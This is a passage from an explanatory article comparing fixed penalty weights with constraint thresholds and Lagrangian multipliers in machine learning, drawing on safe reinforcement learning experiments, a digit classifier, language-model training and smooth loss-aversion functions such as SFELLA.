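The aim is to minimize the total, but the correct answer has the highest total of any angle. Any weight below 1 selects 90°, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 selects 0°, which is far stricter than necessary. The trade-off curve in Space Traders has the same kind of dent, which prevents any weight from selecting DI.

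The ordinary multiplier update fails here too. Depending on the limit, it oscillates around the correct angle or gets stuck at 0° or 90°. After the researchers added the damping term of a PID controller, the method found the correct angle at all eight limits they tried. So the example favours a damped multiplier over a fixed weight, but it gives no reason to expect an undamped one to work.

The damped update is also more like a smooth penalty than it looks. It is mathematically equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on violations to the usual multiplier term. The combination can reach the limit and settle there, whereas a squared penalty alone never quite reaches it, as Space Traders showed, and a multiplier alone may never settle.

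Designers can't easily tell in advance whether their problem has such a dent, because learning the shape of the trade-off curve near the limit requires solving the constrained problem.

### Seven training runs or one

In a second experiment from *Position*, the researchers trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits using at most half of its connections. They started with a very low and a very high penalty weight, and kept narrowing the range between them until the share of connections the network used was within one percentage point of 50%.

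| Run | Penalty weight | Connections in use | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

A constrained method can reach the target in one run. A run took about 8.3 minutes with the constraint and about 8.2 with the penalty, so seven penalized runs take 57 minutes. For a large model, where one run may take weeks, that difference could determine which method is practical.

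The finished networks were almost equally accurate, however. The second run easily met the limit, and its training accuracy was only 0.02 percentage points below that of the seventh. The later runs were needed only because the researchers wanted to get close to 50%. The smaller network might have lost more accuracy on a harder task, but on this one the constraint's only advantage was that it took less tuning.

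*Position* accepts several objections to its case for constraints. A fixed penalty works with ordinary training software, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the damping that prevents this adds settings to choose. A model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data, although this is equally true of a model trained with a penalty. *Position* argues that none of these objections justifies trading away a requirement that is supposed to be non-negotiable.

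Part of the argument for a hard threshold is about accountability, which experiments on accuracy can't settle. If a company raises its limit on unsafe answers from 0% to 1%, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. If it lowers a penalty weight from 2 to 1.5, the effect may be the same, but the change looks like routine tuning. The company could still measure the share of unsafe answers, but would have no stated limit to compare it with.

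### Several requirements at once

The search for weights gets much longer when there are several requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal in an arena while meeting as many as three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, in every combination.

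| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them all and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

This decline depends on how much the requirements conflict with the goal as well as on how many there are. Looking at a marker barely interferes with walking to a goal, and all seven weights satisfied that requirement. Lava lies in the character's way, so avoiding it means giving up some reward, and the weight has to be much closer to the right value. Adding two more requirements as easy as the marker would probably have caused a smaller decline.

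Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits. Each limit caps how often something happens, such as being on lava in at most 1% of steps, so a designer can choose it without running an agent to see what values are typical. The algorithm adjusts one multiplier for each limit. When they imposed the limits one at a time, the character met each one and still learned to reach the goal.

With five limits at once, the agent met them all but failed the task completely. It had settled into a trivial routine that satisfied every limit, and it could hardly change that routine without breaking one. The agent succeeded only after Roy and colleagues added a sixth limit, this one on the primary objective, requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. The new limit gave the agent a reason to break the others temporarily while it learned the task. It learned fastest when the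 multiplier for the new limit could also increase the weight on the ordinary reward for making progress.

They found another weakness by giving the character an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replacing it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had become so large that learning broke down and performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that the weights always add to 1 prevented this.

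The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents in the weight search trained for 3 million steps each, while the agents with five limits trained for 10 million. Some of the 343 failures might have succeeded with more training. But finding those successes would still have required the search, and the 343 runs already add up to more than a billion steps, about a hundred times as many as one of the longer runs. Searching over seven weights for each of five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

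Roy and colleagues also tried the method in a larger world with buildings, uneven ground and jump-pads. With four requirements and the limit on success, the character learned to meet them all, though it needed up to 50 million steps.

### Carefully tuned weights on simulated robots

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) gave fixed weights a better chance in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tried 25 weights on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and averaged ten runs per weight, for a total of 1,000 runs. They treated the weight at which the average cost crossed the usual limit of 25 as the best, then trained agents whose multiplier followed the standard update rule.

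The standard update ended with about the same reward and cost as the best fixed weight when the robot had to move in a circle or reach goals, and it earned more reward when the robot had to press buttons or push a box. The box-pushing result is less certain because those agents were still improving when training ended.

If the fixed weight was already the best of 25, a better final weight can't easily explain the extra reward. Spoor and colleagues attribute it to the order in which the agent learns. The multiplier starts close to zero, so the agent first learns to earn reward and only later learns to stay within the limit. With a fixed weight, the full penalty applies from the first step, and the agent improves more slowly and cautiously. That is a disadvantage in a simulator, but it could help a robot learning in a real warehouse, where collisions early in training do damage.

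The best weight varied widely from task to task, and reward fell as the weight rose above it. One reason for this sensitivity may be that reward and cost rose together in almost a straight line, like the one from TI to II in Space Traders. Spoor and colleagues don't know whether the line results from how these tasks define reward and cost, so weights might be easier to choose on other tasks.

They also compared the standard update with a damped one, which used a PID controller without the derivative term. The table shows the best reward an agent earned while within the limit, and how often it broke the limit after first reaching it.

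| Task | Standard: best reward | Standard: time over the limit | Damped: best reward | Damped: time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Reaching goals | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | never reached the limit |
| Pressing buttons | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Pushing a box | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

Damping made the multiplier steadier on every task but reduced violations on only two. On the goal-reaching task, the damped agent never got its cost down to 25.

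The choice of metric helps the standard update. An agent whose cost keeps swinging above and below the limit gets many chances to record a high reward while it happens to be within the limit. A copy of the agent saved at that moment might have a lower reward or a higher cost when tested again. Spoor and colleagues argue that multiplier methods only aim to approach the limit in the long run, so it is reasonable to save the best version and deploy it later. That version needs a separate test, because the best of many noisy results is unreliable.

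### The settings of adaptive methods

Spoor and colleagues tried only one combination of settings for the damped controller. In their formulas, the standard update has a step size of 0.035, while the part of the controller that accumulates past violations has a strength of 0.0001, 350 times smaller. With an excess cost of 25, that part adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier at each update, so the multiplier may have grown too slowly on the goal-reaching task. The result shows practitioners that damping doesn't work automatically, but it isn't good evidence that a well-tuned controller would fail.

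*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, the software library they used, similarly describes these algorithms as sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break its limits. In the classification experiment, step sizes from 0.00215 to 100 all gave the same result, but each update used all 400 points, so the classifier's average could be measured exactly. A robot's average cost has to be estimated from a limited number of episodes, and a large step size makes the multiplier follow the noise in that estimate.

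Settings also depend on the units of reward and cost, since larger rewards require a larger multiplier, which takes longer to reach. Stooke and colleagues corrected for these scales in their original work on PID controllers. Spoor and colleagues didn't, and they suggest that the best weights might have been more similar across tasks if they had.

Newer methods are designed to reduce the remaining violations. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the PID controller with one that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average costs. These are maximums, so the improvements on a typical task would be smaller.

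*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian method. This combination met the thresholds on every task tested. The paper also tested a stricter kind of hard constraint, which keeps the agent inside a set of states that it estimates to be safe. This often led to very low costs but also low rewards, because a cautious estimate of the safe set rules out useful behaviour too. The multiplier methods that do well in most of these experiments limit only an average.

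A fixed weight on the constraints sometimes works better than one that adapts. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) searches for good designs by testing batches of candidates, without a formula for how a design affects the result. One experiment compared a fixed weight with one that was raised whenever few candidates in a batch were feasible and lowered otherwise. The fixed weight did at least as well on a standard test function with 200 variables, and notably better on a rover route-planning problem.

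The researchers attribute this to noise in the early rounds. Suppose a quarter of all candidates are feasible and each batch contains eight. One batch in ten will contain no feasible candidates by chance, and the rule will then raise the weight although nothing has changed. A fixed weight keeps the search's objective constant. The experiment used only four random starting points per method, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that adapting the weight helps only when the method can measure violations fairly accurately.

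### Language models

For language models, the usual KL penalty removes the ties and jumps seen in Space Traders, so differences between fixed weights and multipliers should come mostly from tuning and imperfect training. The published comparisons don't separate these causes well. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights that were far apart. Moskovitz and colleagues put equal effort into tuning both approaches, but their most successful version also changed the primary objective, so the thresholds may not be the only reason its text was better.

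A method labeled "fixed penalty" can also include a threshold. The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies only to the excess over a limit, so a good result for this method would not be evidence against thresholds.

### A smooth function in place of the threshold

All of these methods except the plain fixed weight need someone to choose a limit. A smooth penalty can avoid this by making each further unit of harm count for more than the last. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested this idea against thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They argue that a designer may not know the right threshold in advance, and that people's concern about a harm may fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed level.

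Their most successful function is called SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It transforms the agent's estimate x of each objective separately:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

The agent then adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. Each extra unit of gain adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of loss subtracts more. An estimate of 20 becomes 3.0 and an estimate of 40 becomes only 3.7, but −1 becomes −1.7 and −3 becomes −19.1. A large gain on the task can therefore make up for a small loss of safety but hardly ever for a big one.

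For example, suppose a robot has three plans:

| Plan | Task value | Safety value | SFELLA total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Medium | 20 | −0.3 | 2.69 |
| Hasty | 40 | −1.5 | 0.23 |

SFELLA selects the medium plan. TLO with a safety threshold of −0.5 does the same, because the careful and medium plans both reach it and the medium plan has the higher task value. With a threshold of −0.1, TLO would select the careful plan.

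### Four small tasks

Smith and colleagues used four grid environments that Vamplew and colleagues had designed to test for side effects:

- In Breakable Bottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and has to deliver two. If it carries two at once, it may drop one at each step with a probability of 10%, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops.
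- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quick solution pushes it into a corner, where it stays, and a slower one pushes it somewhere it can be moved from again.
- In Doors, the agent can take ten steps around a corridor, six steps through doors that it leaves open, or eight if it closes them behind it.

The agents learned for 5,000 episodes, with one reward for the task and another for safety. Smith and colleagues judged them by a separate score that combines task performance with side effects.

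By the end of training, TLO and the best smooth function performed almost equally well. The researchers therefore compared average scores during training, which depend on how quickly an agent learns and how many mistakes it makes along the way. In Breakable Bottles, SFELLA averaged 5.57 and TLO averaged 2.55. The scores on the other three tasks were much closer.

TLO probably learns more slowly here because it often drops bottles while exploring, so every way of finishing the task seems to miss the safety threshold. Until some action reaches the threshold, TLO gives no weight to finishing. The same problem can paralyse a low-impact agent. SFELLA always gives finishing some weight, so it continues to learn about the task while learning to be safe.

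The researchers later tested this explanation by rounding the agent's estimates, in steps of up to 100, before applying SFELLA. Rounding makes a smooth function behave more like a threshold, because small changes no longer have an effect. As the steps got coarser, SFELLA's advantage in Breakable Bottles disappeared. This supports the idea that smoothness helped. However, nobody had tuned the positions of the steps, while TLO's threshold suited these tasks.

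### What happens when the rewards are rescaled

A threshold chosen for one set of units may not work in another. The team expected SFELLA to be less affected by such changes, so they multiplied either the task rewards or the safety rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100.

The robot with three plans shows why that expectation was only half right:

| Change to the rewards | SFELLA selects | TLO with a threshold of −0.5 selects |
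|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Medium |
| Task rewards × 100 | Medium | Medium |
| Task rewards × 0.01 | Careful | Medium |
| Safety rewards × 0.1 | Hasty | Hasty |
| Safety rewards × 10 | Careful | Careful |

SFELLA handles larger task rewards well because the logarithm compresses them. But TLO uses task values only to rank actions, and multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change the ranking. When the safety rewards are rescaled, both methods err in the same direction. SFELLA has no explicit threshold, but its exponential curve becomes steep once losses exceed about 1, so the unit of measurement still determines which harms it penalizes heavily.

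If TLO's choices don't depend on the scale of the task rewards, most of the variation in its scores when that scale changes should be noise. The size of that variation gives a rough way to judge the differences in speed. The next table shows the range of average scores during training across the original task rewards and the four rescaled versions.

| Task | SFELLA | TLO |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 4.36 to 6.90 | 1.52 to 3.35 |
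| Doors | 3.00 to 4.94 | 2.93 to 4.62 |
| Sokoban | 10.54 to 11.06 | 9.90 to 10.91 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 26.44 to 27.86 | 26.40 to 27.56 |

The two ranges don't overlap in Breakable Bottles, so the advantage there is probably real, but they overlap almost completely on the other tasks. Smith and colleagues write that TLO's performance in Breakable Bottles declined as the task reward grew, but it fell from 2.55 to 2.04, which is well within the range of its other scores.

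Rescaling the safety rewards had much larger effects:

| Safety rewards multiplied by | Breakable Bottles: SFELLA | Breakable Bottles: TLO | Sokoban: SFELLA | Sokoban: TLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.67 | −15.22 | −14.76 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 0.52 | −14.36 | −15.24 |
| 1 | 5.57 | 2.55 | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| 10 | 4.21 | −0.05 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 | 2.97 | 10.67 |

In Sokoban, both TLO and SFELLA failed badly when the safety rewards were a tenth of their original size, presumably because the penalty for pushing the box into the corner was too small to deter the agent. When the rewards were a hundred times their original size, SFELLA did worse than TLO on three of the four tasks. At that scale, an estimated safety value of −0.1 becomes −10, which SFELLA turns into about −22,000, so even a tiny error in the estimate can outweigh everything the agent could earn from the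 task.

The team later repeated each condition 100 times. With rescaled safety rewards, SFELLA did better than TLO in 5 of 16 comparisons and worse in 2, and the other 9 showed no clear difference. At the original scale, SFELLA did poorly in Sokoban, where it had previously matched TLO, so the first set of results may have been partly luck. Final performance was equal on the other three tasks. The prediction that a smooth function would be more robust therefore got only mixed support.

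### Which smooth function, and which score?

SFELLA was the best of four smooth functions that Smith and colleagues tried, and they picked it after seeing the results. The others were much less consistent. Their scores on the original versions of two tasks, with TLO for comparison, were:

| Function | Task values | Safety values | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFELLA | logarithm for gains, exponential for losses | same | 4.31 | 11.06 |
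| ELA | 1 − e⁻ˣ | same | 3.20 | 10.55 |
| LELA | 1 − e⁻ˣ + x | same | 8.63 | −14.97 |
| SEBA | x | −x² | −0.56 | −15.35 |
| TLO | x | threshold | 4.51 | 10.91 |

LELA was the best of the five in Doors, but it failed in Sokoban. ELA did reasonably well in both, but when the task rewards were 100 times larger, its score in Doors fell to −27.93. The smooth functions' scores often differed more from one another than SFELLA's did from the threshold's. A designer who uses a smooth penalty instead of a threshold still has to choose a curve and a scale, and a bad choice can do as much harm as a bad threshold.

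The comparison also depends on the score, a weighted sum in which one unit of safety counts as much as 10 to 50 units of task performance, varying by environment. The researchers call this weighting arbitrary. The sum rewards every gain in safety, including gains beyond the threshold, where TLO deliberately ignores any improvement. If an operator only needed to keep broken bottles below a fixed number, the share of episodes that met that limit would be a fairer measure, and it might rank the methods differently.
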